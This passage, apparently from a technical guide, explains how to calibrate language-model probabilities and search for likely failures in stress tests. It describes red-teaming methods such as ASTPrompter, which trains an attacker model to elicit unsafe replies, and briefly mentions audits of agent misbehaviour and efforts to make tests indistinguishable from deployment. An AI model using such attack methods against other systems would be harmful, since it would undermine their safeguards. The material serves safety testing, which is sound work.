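In the last example, $b = -5.3$ corrects the error. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) shows how much the extra parameter can help. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence in its judgements about edited headlines from a humour dataset had an ECE of 0.329. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.136 and Platt scaling to 0.031. Platt scaling made the forecasts well calibrated on average, but they still gave little information about individual cases. Their Brier score was 0.235, barely better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 per cent would get.

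*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the model and its calibration together. The method requires access to the weights and takes more work than fitting one or two numbers.

### Fitting a monotone map

Isotonic regression assumes only that an event's true probability never falls as the model's probability rises, not that a simple formula links the two. The tester sorts past cases by the model's probability, divides them into groups, counts how often the event followed in each group, and merges neighbouring groups whose frequencies are out of order. In this invented example, each group contains 1,000 orders.

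| Model's probability of lateness | Orders late | Observed rate | Rate after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Second quarter | 6 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Third quarter | 4 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Highest quarter | 30 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The rates for the second and third groups are in the wrong sequence, so the tester merges them into one group with 10 late orders in 2,000. The tester then gives each new order the rate of the group its score falls into. In the humour test, this method reduced GPT-5-mini's ECE to 0.028, about the same as Platt scaling.

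A monotone map suits a model that ranks events correctly but assigns them the wrong probabilities. In the earlier example of sequences A and B, a model gave B's rare event a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.0005, and the search returned the wrong sequence. Mapping 0.002 to 0.0005 ranks A above B again. But the tester needs enough data to learn the correct value, and measuring a rate of 0.0005 to within about 30 per cent takes roughly 11 occurrences of the event, or about 22,000 observations.

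A calibration map can't separate cases with the same score. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini's confidence was exactly 1.0 on 45.7 per cent of MMLU questions, so any map must treat those answers alike. A monotone map also preserves the order of the scores, so if a model assigns a higher probability to a female chef than to a male one, the corrected probabilities will too.

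Fitting a separate calibration map for each category of disturbance is best, because a false invoice and a late delivery with the same score can occur at very different rates. The tester then has to rescale the categories' probabilities so that they again add up to one in each state.

### Reweighting personas

When a model writes too many personas of one kind, the tester can give each persona a weight,

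$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{share in the population}}{\text{share among the personas}}.$$

In the earlier invented case, 30 per cent of real sales managers are over 55, but only 6 per cent of the model's personas are. Each persona over 55 gets a weight of $0.30/0.06 = 5$ and each younger one a weight of $0.70/0.94 = 0.74$. Weighting reduces precision, so averages over 1,000 personas weighted this way are about as precise as averages over 495 unweighted ones.

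Matching several characteristics at once is harder, because the tester may know the share of managers over 55 and the share at small firms, but not the share who are both. Raking adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time. Suppose 60 per cent of real managers work at small firms, and 1,000 personas include 20 managers over 55 at small firms, 40 over 55 at large firms, 180 younger ones at small firms and 760 younger ones at large firms. Weighting by age raises the over-55s to their target of 30 per cent, but leaves small firms at 23 per cent. Weighting by firm size then raises small firms to 60 per cent, but also raises the over-55s to 36 per cent. The tester repeats the two steps until both shares settle at their targets.

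Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, applied raking to a public set of a million Korean personas. They compared the personas with the population register by sex, age and province, using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the share of any group. Raking reduced the distance from 1.81 to 0.73 percentage points, and weighting each of the 204 combinations of sex, age and province separately made the match exact. None of the weights was extreme, but this was an easy case because a statistical model had assigned the demographics and the language model only wrote the descriptions.

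Their results also depend on the date of the population figures. Before any weighting, the distance ranged from 0.75 to 2.22 percentage points across 19 monthly registers, so a tester should record which population the weights refer to and the date of its figures.

Reweighting cannot always correct a set of personas that a language model invents freely, and it cannot restore a group that has no personas. Only 0.05 per cent of the GPT-4o personas in *The Personality Trap* were black, or about four across ten sets of 826. Matching the US share of 13.6 per cent would require giving each a weight of about 270, so about four personas would represent a seventh of the population.

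In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) weighted personas by their answers to a personality questionnaire instead of by demographics. They kept the 70 per cent of personas whose answers were most under-represented among the personas relative to the answers of a million real people, then sampled from these according to how closely they matched the human answers. Their personas had errors 38 to 50 per cent lower than the best competing set, depending on the model that played them. Much of that advantage came from using summaries of real people's social media posts as personas. The selection reduced the average error by 29 per cent on the questionnaire used to fit it, but by only about 5 per cent on three others.

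Weighting also doesn't change each persona's answers. *Synthia* (2025) matched personas to the demographics of real survey respondents, but the distance between the distributions of the personas' answers and the real ones was still 0.34 to 0.49, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for human answers. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) adds that more detailed personas may make the match worse if the details come from a different population.

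Drawing the characteristics from real data before the model writes anything is usually simpler. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes simulated Twitter users whose ages follow each age group's census share multiplied by the share of that group that uses Twitter. The second factor matters because the simulation represents Twitter users, not the whole country. The model's own tendencies determine any characteristics the tester leaves unspecified. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) took occupations from the census for England and Wales but let GPT-4 write the biographies, which described 200 men and 102 women.

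### Taking the rate from records and the details from the model

The same division of labour, which the late-delivery notice has already illustrated, works for all disturbances. Let $k$ be the category of a disturbance and $d$ its details. Then

$$\log p(x \mid s) = \log p(k \mid s) + \log P(d \mid k, s).$$

The first term comes from logs or incident rates, and the language model supplies only the second. The calculation below uses invented numbers for the three disturbances in the packaging market. One time step is a morning, and the rates cover all six buyers together.

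| Disturbance | Log-probability of the text | Rate of the category | Details, given the category | Product | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sellers withdraw their quotes, with no new quote by noon | −26.3 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| A delivery will be five days late | −48.0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 | −4.20 |
| A false invoice arrives, below the approval limit | −57.0 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 | −3.51 |

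By text score alone, the withdrawn quotes are the most likely disturbance and the false invoice is the least likely. They differ by 30.7 nats, a factor of more than ten trillion. Under the factored score, the order reverses and the false invoice is 30 times as likely as the withdrawn quotes. The text scores differ so much mainly because one disturbance is a short sentence and the others are whole messages.

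In this design, the language model can never make a disturbance more likely than its category, because the probability of the details cannot exceed one. It can still make a disturbance far too unlikely. If it gave invoices below the approval limit a probability of 0.006 instead of 0.6, the false invoice would fall to last place. The tester can check such values wherever a category has enough cases. With 200 late deliveries on record, the share that were five days late has a standard error of about 0.025 if the true share is 0.15, which is precise enough to expose a serious mistake.

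The rates should depend on the state as far as the records allow. Suppose the records cover 2,000 mornings, about eight years of trading, and four or more sellers withdrew their quotes on four of those mornings. All four were among the ten mornings when the price of cardboard jumped. The rate is then 0.4 after a jump and close to zero otherwise. On a morning with a jump, the withdrawn quotes have a probability of $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and become the most likely of the three. If the search can choose the price jump as a disturbance, the jump's probability of 0.005 must also be counted, but only once.

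Because there are only four cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall rate is wide, running from about 0.0005 to 0.005, a range of 2.2 nats. The false invoice would still rank above the withdrawn quotes anywhere in that range, but two disturbances with closer scores might not have a clear order. A tester should therefore carry these intervals through to the final ranking.

A company with too few incidents to estimate a rate may have to use its industry's rate. The tester then has to convert that rate to the unit used in the test, such as false invoices per buyer per morning, and adjust for differences such as a better spam filter.

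### Events that nobody has recorded

Many of the disturbances that interest a stress tester have never happened to the company. If an event has a probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent observations, the chance of seeing no case is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the data cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Seeing no case in 30,000 observations shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 10,000. This bound assumes the observations are independent. If the 30,000 orders came from 600 mornings, and whatever disrupts one order tends to disrupt the whole morning, the evidence is closer to 600 observations and the bound rises to about 1 in 200.

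No recalibration method can determine an event's rate from data that contain no cases of it. Isotonic regression gives a group without any cases a rate of zero, which excludes the event from the search, as truncation would. Platt scaling gives a small positive rate, but only by assuming that the pattern among common events also holds for rare ones.

Suppose the company has 30,000 messages on record, and these buyers have never received a false invoice from a seller's hacked email account. The rate per message could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, which are log-probabilities of −9.2 and −16.1 nats. The language model's score may imply a rate in between, but the records can't confirm it. The tester can run the search with both values. If the hacked account is part of the most likely failure only at the higher value, the ranking of failures depends on an unknown rate. Lowering the upper bound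 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would take three million independent messages without a case, which probably means pooling the records of many companies.

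## Running the search for the most likely failure

*ASTPrompter* is the clearest example of an adaptive stress test built on language-model likelihoods. It searches for likely text that leads a language model to write something unsafe. Hardy, Liu and colleagues at Stanford released it in 2024 and revised it in 2025.

### How ASTPrompter works

The main experiment uses two copies of Llama-3.1 8B. One copy is the system under test and never changes. The other is the attacker, which the researchers train. Each run starts from a harmless Reddit conversation. The attacker and the tested model then take turns to continue it, three times each. A classifier called Llama Guard 3 then gives the probability that a piece of text is unsafe. The reward for an attacker's text $w$ of $n$ tokens, after the conversation $c$, is

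$$R = \alpha h_1 + \zeta h_2 + \gamma\,\frac{\log P(w \mid c)}{n},$$

where $h_1$ is the classifier's score for the tested model's reply, $h_2$ is its score for the attacker's text and the reply together, and $P$ is the tested model's own probability. The weights $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts, and the main results use $\gamma = 0.25$.

The attacker learns from comparisons. At each point in a conversation it writes two candidate texts, the tested model replies to both, and the candidate with the higher reward wins. For a winner $w^+$ and a loser $w^-$, training minimises

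$$\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(w^+)}{P_\theta(w^-)} - \log\frac{P_0(w^+)}{P_0(w^-)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right]^2,$$

where $P_\theta$ is the attacker and $P_0$ is the model it started from. With $\beta = 0.01$, the attacker should end up favouring the winner by 50 nats more than the original model did. Only the order of the two rewards matters here. A pair whose rewards differ by 0.01 has the same target as a pair whose rewards differ by 1.

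The researchers compared the trained attacker with four other sources of text. They counted a reply as unsafe if the classifier put the probability that it was unsafe above 0.5.

| Source of the text | Mean log perplexity | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker | 3.667 | 39.0% |
| Llama fine-tuned on provocative prompts | 3.527 | 7.4% |
| Untuned Llama | 3.067 | 2.6% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier attack method | 4.415 | 5.7% |
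| Prompts that people wrote to provoke chatbots | 4.275 | 3.0% |

The attacker finds failures at 15 times the rate of the untuned model and five times the rate of the best alternative. All the results come from one random seed, so they do not measure how much the rate varies between training runs.

### Is the text still likely?

*ASTPrompter* concludes that the attack causes almost no change in perplexity compared with the model's normal output. The difference in its table is 0.600 nats per token, which looks small only because it is a per-token average. Over 20 tokens it adds up to 12 nats, making the attacker's text about 160,000 times less likely than the untuned model's. Over 40 tokens the factor is about 26 billion.

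The paper's statement that its inputs are 2.1 times more likely also seems to be a per-token average, since it matches the per-token comparison with AdvPrompter, $e^{4.415-3.667} = 2.1$. Over 20 tokens, the attacker's inputs would be about three million times more likely than AdvPrompter's, so the average understates the result.

The paper's experiment on how well attacks transfer between models fits the claim better. There, the Llama attacker's text had a log perplexity of 3.170 under Llama, 0.10 above the untuned model's figure in the first experiment. That difference makes a 20-token text about eight times less likely. But the replies were less harmful, with a mean classifier score of 0.227 instead of 0.425.

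Under the tested model, the human-written prompts are 0.608 nats per token less likely than the attacker's text, which makes a 20-token message from a real person about 190,000 times less probable than one from the trained attacker. Some of the difference arises because people wrote those prompts for other conversations, but a high score under the tested model is still poor evidence that a person would write the attacker's text.

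The sampling settings also limit what the search can find. The researchers sampled all text at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.7. Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens at each step, so the attacker could never propose a text that used an excluded token.

The transfer experiment suggests that training also stopped short of the best attack. An attacker trained against Mistral 7B had a mean score of 0.701 against Llama, compared with 0.227 for the attacker trained against Llama itself. The Mistral attacker's text was almost as likely under Llama, at 3.229 nats per token. The reward would therefore favour that text by a wide margin, but training a copy of Llama did not produce anything like it. *ASTPrompter* suggests that Mistral's developers may have filtered its training data less. A tester can guard against missing a better attack by starting the search from several generating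 models and scoring all their candidates in the same way.

### Why a weighted sum can miss the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely disturbance among those that cause a failure. *ASTPrompter* instead adds harm and likelihood, so a more harmful reply can make up for a less likely prompt. The two objectives can lead to different answers. In this invented example, three messages have the same length, a single harm score replaces the reward's two, and any score above 0.5 counts as a failure.

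| Message | Harm score | Log-probability per token | Reward at $\gamma = 0.25$ | Reward at $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | −2.0 | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| Q | 0.51 | −3.0 | −0.24 | −0.99 |
| R | 0.95 | −4.0 | −0.05 | −1.05 |

Q is the most likely failure. At $\gamma = 0.25$ the search returns R, which is more harmful but much less likely. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it returns P, which is not a failure. No value of $\gamma$ makes the search return Q, because Q scores higher than R only if $\gamma$ is above 0.44 and higher than P only if $\gamma$ is below 0.41. On a graph of harm against likelihood, Q lies below the straight line from P to R, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects such a point.

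*ASTPrompter* argues that its reward behaves like the original one because the harm terms are near zero for safe replies and dominate for very unsafe ones. This describes the two extremes well enough, but the most likely failure will often be a borderline case like Q, which the argument doesn't cover.

The weight's effect also depends on text length. At $\gamma = 0.25$, a gain of 0.25 in the harm terms compensates for a loss of one nat per token, which makes a 5-token text 148 times less likely and a 20-token text 485 million times less likely.

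*ASTPrompter* varied $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and found, as expected, that less weight on likelihood gave more unsafe replies and higher perplexity. Yet for every source of text, the low-perplexity prompts succeeded most often. These findings are compatible because the first is about attackers trained with different weights, while the second is about texts from the same source. A tester who uses a weighted sum can run such a sweep, keep every candidate that causes a failure at any weight, and rank the failures by likelihood alone.

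### How large the failure bonus must be

The original reward avoids the problem by giving every failure the same bonus. Lee and colleagues require only that the bonus and the penalty for a miss be sufficiently far apart. With text, that gap may need to be hundreds of nats. Three 20-token messages at the trained attacker's average of 3.667 nats per token have a total log-probability of −220, while three one-word messages at −4 each total −12. If the long messages cause a failure and the short ones do not, the safe run still scores higher with a bonus of 100, at −12 against −120, before any penalty for the miss. Ten notices like the earlier one that scored −48 would require a bonus of nearly 500.

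The tester can set the bonus after finding the first failure. Let $L$ be the log-probability of that failure. A safe run cannot score above zero, because its log-probabilities and the penalty for a miss are all zero or negative. Any bonus above $-L$ therefore makes that failure outscore every safe run, and a more likely failure will score higher still.

Event scores are much smaller in magnitude than text scores. Suppose the first failure in the packaging market involves a late delivery at −4.20, a false invoice at −3.51 and ten quiet mornings at −0.05 each. Its log-probability is −8.2, so a bonus of 9 is enough to offset it. The text scores of the delivery notice and the invoice alone would add up to −105.

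Until the search finds a failure, the bonus has no effect, so the miss distance has to guide the search. If that distance runs from 0 to 1 while the log-probabilities run into the hundreds, the search will mostly learn to send short, bland messages. Multiplying the miss distance by a large constant corrects this without changing how failures compare with each other.

### Searching without a likelihood

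Chakraborty and colleagues do not use likelihood. Their systems under test are language models that drive a simulated car on a motorway, choosing at each moment whether to change lanes, accelerate, slow down or carry on. The search changes what the model reads. It can remove up to three of four kinds of sensor data (position, speed, acceleration and lane), which gives 15 possible combinations of sensors. It can also add noise, shuffle the order of the details, remove worked examples, and switch between a conservative and an aggressive system prompt. With two choices for each of these four changes, there are $15 \times 2^4 = 240$ settings.

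The researchers freeze the traffic at one moment and sample five decisions from the model under each setting. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and spends more trials on branches that have done well. Each step earns the change in a measure $U$ of how undesirable the decisions are, such as how much they disagree or how little reward they earn from the driving simulator. Over a whole path these changes add up to

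$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big[U(s_{k+1})-U(s_k)\big] = U(s_K),$$

because $U(s_1)$ is zero. The total depends only on the last setting, however improbable the changes that produced it.

Searches that covered only a quarter of the settings found about the same share of unstable settings as full searches. In the full searches, Llama 3.2 3B chose three or more different actions in about 60 per cent of settings, and Qwen 3 8B did so in 24 per cent.

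It also needs only the tested model's answers, so it works with commercial services that return no log-probabilities. *ASTPrompter* needs token probabilities, as Chakraborty and colleagues point out, because it uses the tested model as its own disturbance model. A tester who scores disturbances with a separate model needs token probabilities only from that model and can treat the tested model as a black box.

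The method loses any way to tell a common sensor fault from a rare one. Suppose the lane data drop out at one moment in 100, while position and speed each drop out independently at one moment in 1,000. Losing the lane data is then 10,000 times as likely as losing position and speed together, but the search scores the two equally if they lead to equally bad driving. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could add a penalty for the less likely faults. Here the penalty would be the logarithm of a failure rate from maintenance records, which requires no language model. The developer, however, chooses the system prompt and the worked examples, so these have no natural rate of occurrence. A tester should compare them as designs instead of scoring them as disturbances.

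*CART* (2026), which adapts its attacks on language models to earlier results, also searches without a likelihood. It usually produced more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts, and it spent most of its tests on the kinds of failure that kept yielding new variants. One kind, in which a model reveals its identity, got fewer tests but had the highest failure rate. *CART* states that the share of tests spent on each kind of failure does not estimate how common that failure is in the real world.

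### Why the most probable text is often unusual

Even with the right objective, maximising likelihood can produce text that hardly anyone would write. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains why with a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. In 20 tosses, a search for the most likely sequence would return 20 heads, which happens about once in 1,250 trials. Any particular sequence of 14 heads and 6 tails is 161 times less likely, but there are 38,760 such sequences, and more than 53 per cent of trials produce 13, 14 or 15 heads.

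Text behaves similarly. A model's entropy is the average of $-\log P$ over the texts it generates, and most of the long texts it generates have a per-token value close to the per-token average. The most probable text is well outside this range. Beam search looks for the most probable text, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* reports that developers have largely abandoned it for conversation and creative writing because the results are short, bland or repetitive. Beam search still works well for translation, where the input largely determines the output.

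A better model would not remove the problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, consider a scientific paper with $2^{100}$ equally good possible abstracts, and training data in which a share $\varepsilon$ of the abstracts has been replaced by one of ten useless texts. A perfect model gives each good abstract a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/2^{100}$ and each useless text $\varepsilon/10$. A useless text is therefore the most probable one whenever

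$$\varepsilon > \frac{10}{2^{100}+10} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{-30}.$$

If there are only 20 good texts, as with translations of a simple sentence, the share of useless texts has to exceed a third. The required share falls as the number of good texts grows.

Yoshida and colleagues also found the exact most probable reply of several real models, using a search that discards any partial reply already less probable than the best complete reply found so far. For LLaMA-7B, the most probable reply was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 prompts. For two versions that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16 and 7.7 per cent, but some of their most probable replies only repeated part of the prompt. Dividing the log-probability by length does not solve the copying problem, because a copied prompt can be as long as a real answer.

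Scoring event classes instead of exact texts removes much of the problem, just as counting heads makes 14 heads the most likely result of 20 tosses of a coin biased towards heads. The search must still choose the wording within each event, and it can still drift towards odd text.

### Why repetition scores well

Repetition is the most common form of such text. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) describes repetitive loops and dull, generic wording as the two main ways language models still fail at open-ended writing. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that a reasoning model's next-token distribution looks fairly normal when a loop begins, but the model becomes more confident as it repeats the same text.

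An experiment in that paper shows that even rare loops in the training data can keep a model repeating itself. The researchers trained a model on a synthetic task and replaced one example in 1,000 with an endless loop. This made no noticeable difference early in a generation. But once the model had repeated itself a few times, the loop became the best explanation of the text so far, and the probability of another repeat rose towards 1.

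Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose an ordinary text repeats a phrase with probability 0.1 each time (an invented figure), while a looping text always does. After $k$ repeats, the probability that the text is a loop is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.1^k},$$

which is 0.50 after three repeats and 0.99 after five. However long the loop continues, its total log-probability stays above $\log 0.001$, or −6.9. An ordinary 40-token message at 2 nats per token scores −80.

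### Repetitive nonsense in TinyStories

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* gives a detailed example from TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Since the model should produce easy text, the researchers treated hard-to-read stories as unwanted behaviour. They measured difficulty with the automated readability index, which rises with characters per word and words per sentence. Every story continued the same 16-token opening for 100 tokens.

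To find rare stories, they used transition path sampling, a method from statistical physics. Like power sampling, it has the model rewrite the current story from a random point onwards, then accepts or rejects the new version. If $\phi$ is the readability index of the old story and $\phi'$ that of the new one, it accepts the new story with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\; e^{-\lambda(\phi'-\phi)}\right).$$

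A negative $\lambda$ favours difficult stories. With $\lambda = -0.5$, for example, the method always accepts a harder story, and accepts a fall in the index from 12 to 8 with probability $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. The model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the model wrote the new ending in proportion to them. The method therefore needs only completions from the model, as does the search by Chakraborty and colleagues, but it still takes likelihood into account.

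The researchers used ten increasing strengths of $\lambda$ in each direction, with 40,000 steps at each. They generated about 400 million tokens for each quantity they studied, roughly as many as for the ordinary sampling they used as a comparison. Parallel runs at the same strength should agree, so the researchers discarded samples where the runs disagreed.

For most stories, harder text had a slightly lower log-probability. The most extreme stories, which included the completions that repeated one syllable dozens of times, did not follow this pattern. The repetition produced enormous words that the index rated as extremely difficult, but the log-probability stayed high, so the nonsense scored well on both failure and likelihood. Some runs also got stuck in such text because nearly any new ending would have been easier to read.

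TinyStories-8M is a small model, and a larger one may need more selection pressure before it produces anything similar. But the researchers drew samples rather than maximising likelihood, and requiring an extreme readability score was still enough to produce the nonsense. Every story had 100 new tokens, so fixing the length did not prevent it.

### Accepting a range of likelihoods

One remedy is to stop rewarding likelihood once a text is as likely as ordinary text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* describes typical sampling, which applies this idea to single tokens. Typical sampling keeps only tokens whose $-\log P$ is within $\delta$ of the entropy, so it can exclude the most probable token as well as very improbable ones. The right value of $\delta$ is hard to choose.

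For whole messages, a tester can set the range from data. Suppose 1,000 ordinary messages of 40 tokens have an average log-probability of −80 and a standard deviation of 12.6. Accepting scores within two standard deviations of the mean gives a range from about −105 to −55. A message that repeats one syllable and scores −15 falls outside this range.

Rare events can still score within this range. Mentioning an event with a probability of one in 10,000 lowers the score by only about 9.2 nats, from −80 to −89, so a score within the range gives little information about how likely the event is. The tester should use the range only to check the wording, and rank the failures by their event scores.

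Automatic outage notices are real messages, but they have fixed wording and a very high likelihood, so they need their own range. A message can also reach the right average by combining a loop with gibberish. For example, if half its tokens score 0 nats and half score 4, the average is 2 nats per token. Checking the scores of short passages as well as the total would expose such a message.

A tester can also restrict the search to texts with some property that nonsense lacks. Yoshida and colleagues used length, searching a translation model and a story model for the most probable text of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. Nearly all the results were fluent once the length allowed a complete sentence. TinyStories shows that fixing the length is not enough when the text is longer and the search pushes it toward extremes, so a tester would also need to exclude text that repeats itself or copies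 the prompt.

### Sampling failures instead of maximising

The tester can also look for a sample of failures in place of the single most likely one. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) defines the target as the disturbance model restricted to failures:

$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) = \begin{cases} p(x)/P_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } x \text{ fails}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

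In the earlier example, one failure had a probability of 0.001 and 200 others had 0.0004 each. A search for the maximum returns the first every time. Sampling returns it in about 1.2 per cent of draws and one of the other 200 in the rest. If those 200 share a cause, the engineer will see that cause at once. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) names convergence on a single failure as the main disadvantage of search methods, and trains a generative model to reproduce the whole distribution of failures.

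Transition path sampling is a simple way to sample failures when the disturbances are messages. The tester starts from a run that failed, cuts it at a random step, lets the disturbance model generate new disturbances from there, and replays the simulation. If the new run also fails, it replaces the old one with probability $\min(1, n/n')$, where $n$ is the length of the old run and $n'$ the length of the new one. Otherwise, the tester keeps the old run and counts it again. After enough repetitions, failures appear in proportion to their probability.

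This procedure can be slow because a chain that starts in one kind of failure will seldom reach another if only safe runs lie between them. The tester can start several chains from different failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* also warns that a yes-or-no measure doesn't indicate whether sampling is getting closer to a failure, and recommends a quantity that changes gradually. For the buyers, that could be the number of days until a factory runs out of packaging.

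Once trained, a model that samples failures directly is faster. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains models to imitate the distribution of prompts that would lead to a chosen behaviour. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trains an attacker to write prompts in proportion to a reward that combines toxicity with likelihood under a reference model. The researchers found the two hard to balance, much as with $\gamma$ in *ASTPrompter*, so they added a second stage that fine-tuned a fresh model on the best prompts from the first.

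Sampling gives nonsense no more weight than the model's own probabilities do, but that can still be too much. The more reliable the system, the more the samples depend on the model's errors about strange text. Suppose the model gives a probability of $10^{-12}$ to a repetitive message that always causes a failure. About one sampled failure in a million will be this message if ordinary failures have a total probability of $10^{-6}$, but half will be if that total is only $10^{-12}$.

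### Tree search over random seeds

Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X with a tree search that controls only the simulator's random seeds. This method also suits language models, with each seed producing one message sampled at a temperature of 1. The search can choose among these messages, but it cannot edit a message word by word to raise its likelihood.

Each point in the tree is a list of the seeds so far. When the search has visited a point $N$ times, it tries a new seed if it has tried fewer than $kN^a$ there, where $k$ and $a$ are constants. With $k = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, it tries up to 10 seeds in 100 visits. Otherwise it returns to the seed with the highest value of

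$$Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{m}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward after that seed, $m$ is the number of times the search has used it, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point and finishes the run with random seeds. It also remembers the best complete run, which might otherwise be lost because many of its seeds were never part of the tree.

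The constant $c$ has to match the scale of the rewards. After 1,000 visits to a point and 10 uses of a seed, the square root is 0.83. With $c = 1$, exploration adds less than one nat, which is negligible if summed text scores make the rewards differ by 200. With event scores and a bonus of about 10, starting with $c$ between 5 and 20 would be reasonable.

Random seeds make nonsense very unlikely. If the model writes a certain kind of nonsense with probability $q$, the chance that it appears among $n$ sampled messages is at most $nq$. If $q$ is one in a trillion, a search that samples a million messages has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing it.

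Rare but real events are just as hard to reach this way. If one message in 1,000 is a false invoice, the search needs 1,000 seeds on average to produce one. In the packaging market, the tester can let the search choose the event class, such as a false invoice below the approval limit, and use seeds only to sample the wording. The reward then includes the log-probability of that class, taken from company records. The tester should save the text of every message, because a hosted model may return different messages for the same seed.

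## Checking a failure and estimating how often it would occur

The search produces a list of failures, each with a score. The top failure may be the most likely one, or the scoring model may have overrated it, since overrated failures tend to rise to the top of a long list. Suppose 1,000 failures are equally likely, and the model's scores for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 nats. The highest score will then be about 6.5 nats too high on average. Before showing the leading failures to an engineer, a tester should score them again in ways that would produce different errors.

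### Scoring the failures again

The tester scores the best 50 or so failures with base models from at least two other families. Models from one family share training data, so they probably share many errors. All these runs use $T = 1$ without truncation, except for messages written by a simulated agent, which need the agent's own settings. The tester then repeats the scoring under a second neutral prompt, such as an email thread instead of an order log.

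The results for the packaging market might look like this, using invented numbers. Each score includes the chance that the buyers fail when the disturbance happens.

| Failure | Model used in the search | Model from another family | Model from a third family | Search's model, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seller's hacked account redirects a payment | −7.0 | −13.5 | −12.8 | −9.9 |
| A buyer pays a false invoice | −7.4 | −7.9 | −7.5 | −7.6 |
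| Four sellers withdraw quotes and a factory runs out | −7.6 | −7.4 | −8.0 | −7.7 |
| A late delivery makes a factory run out | −8.8 | −9.3 | −8.7 | −9.0 |

The hacked account fails the check. It ranked first in the search but last in every other column, and the models' estimates of its probability differ by a factor of up to 665. The company has no record of such an event, so its probability came entirely from a language model. The tester should report it as a possible failure of unknown likelihood. For the other three failures, the rate comes from the company's records and only the details come from the model, so their scores vary much less. The false invoice and the withdrawn quotes change order, so they count as tied, and the late delivery stays below both.

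Per-token averages are not comparable between model families, because each family divides text into tokens differently. A message with a log-probability of −60 averages −1.5 if one model splits it into 40 tokens and −1.2 if another splits it into 50. The tester should compare total log-probabilities or, better, the differences in total between failures under each model.

Two results point to a fault in the settings. If the order changes when the tester moves from the search's settings to $T = 1$, the search was probably using tempered scores. If a message scores minus infinity, some step is still truncating.

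To check whether a failure or its score depends on the exact wording, the tester has a language model rewrite the messages in the failure 20 times without changing their event class, and scores each version. The event score should hardly change. If it drops by several nats, the search had found a wording whose likelihood the model overestimates, such as one with a repeated phrase. The tester also replays each version to see how many still cause the failure.

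Agreement between model families is weaker evidence than disagreement because the families can share errors. They all learned from text that over-reports dramatic events, and words related to the context raised the scores of impossible events in every model that Michaelov and colleagues tested. The next check therefore uses real disturbances.

### Mixing in real disturbances

The tester collects, say, 40 real incidents from the company's records and mixes them with two sets of invented ones. One set is deliberately implausible, with deliveries five years late and invoices approved by purchase orders. The other contains the search's leading failures. For each set, the tester pairs every real incident with every invented one and calculates the share of pairs in which the real disturbance has the higher score.

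That share should be close to 1 for the implausible set. If it is near 0.5, the score does not separate implausible disturbances from real ones. For the search's failures, a share of about 0.5 is a good result, because it means they score like real incidents. A share near 1 means that the search has returned events the model rates as less likely than nearly all recorded incidents. A share near 0 is the most suspicious result, because it means that the search has found text the model rates as more likely than real incidents, which often happens with bland or repetitive messages. With 40 disturbances in each set, chance alone moves the share by about 0.065 either way.

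The real examples need to be as unusual as the invented ones, or the test will only separate troubled examples from routine ones. The comparison in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* avoids this by including 10 sessions in which the model misbehaved among its 30 real sessions (2026), so misbehaviour does not reveal that a session is a test.

Researchers who audit language models use a similar measure, called the realism win rate. In an audit, one model invents a scenario and simulates the environment while another model acts in it. A judge then compares the audit's transcript with a real one and picks the more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit transcript, so 50 per cent means the judge cannot tell them apart. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid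 and Roger, 2026) reports an average win rate of 4.6 per cent for coding audits, which rose to 32.8 per cent when the auditing model had real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

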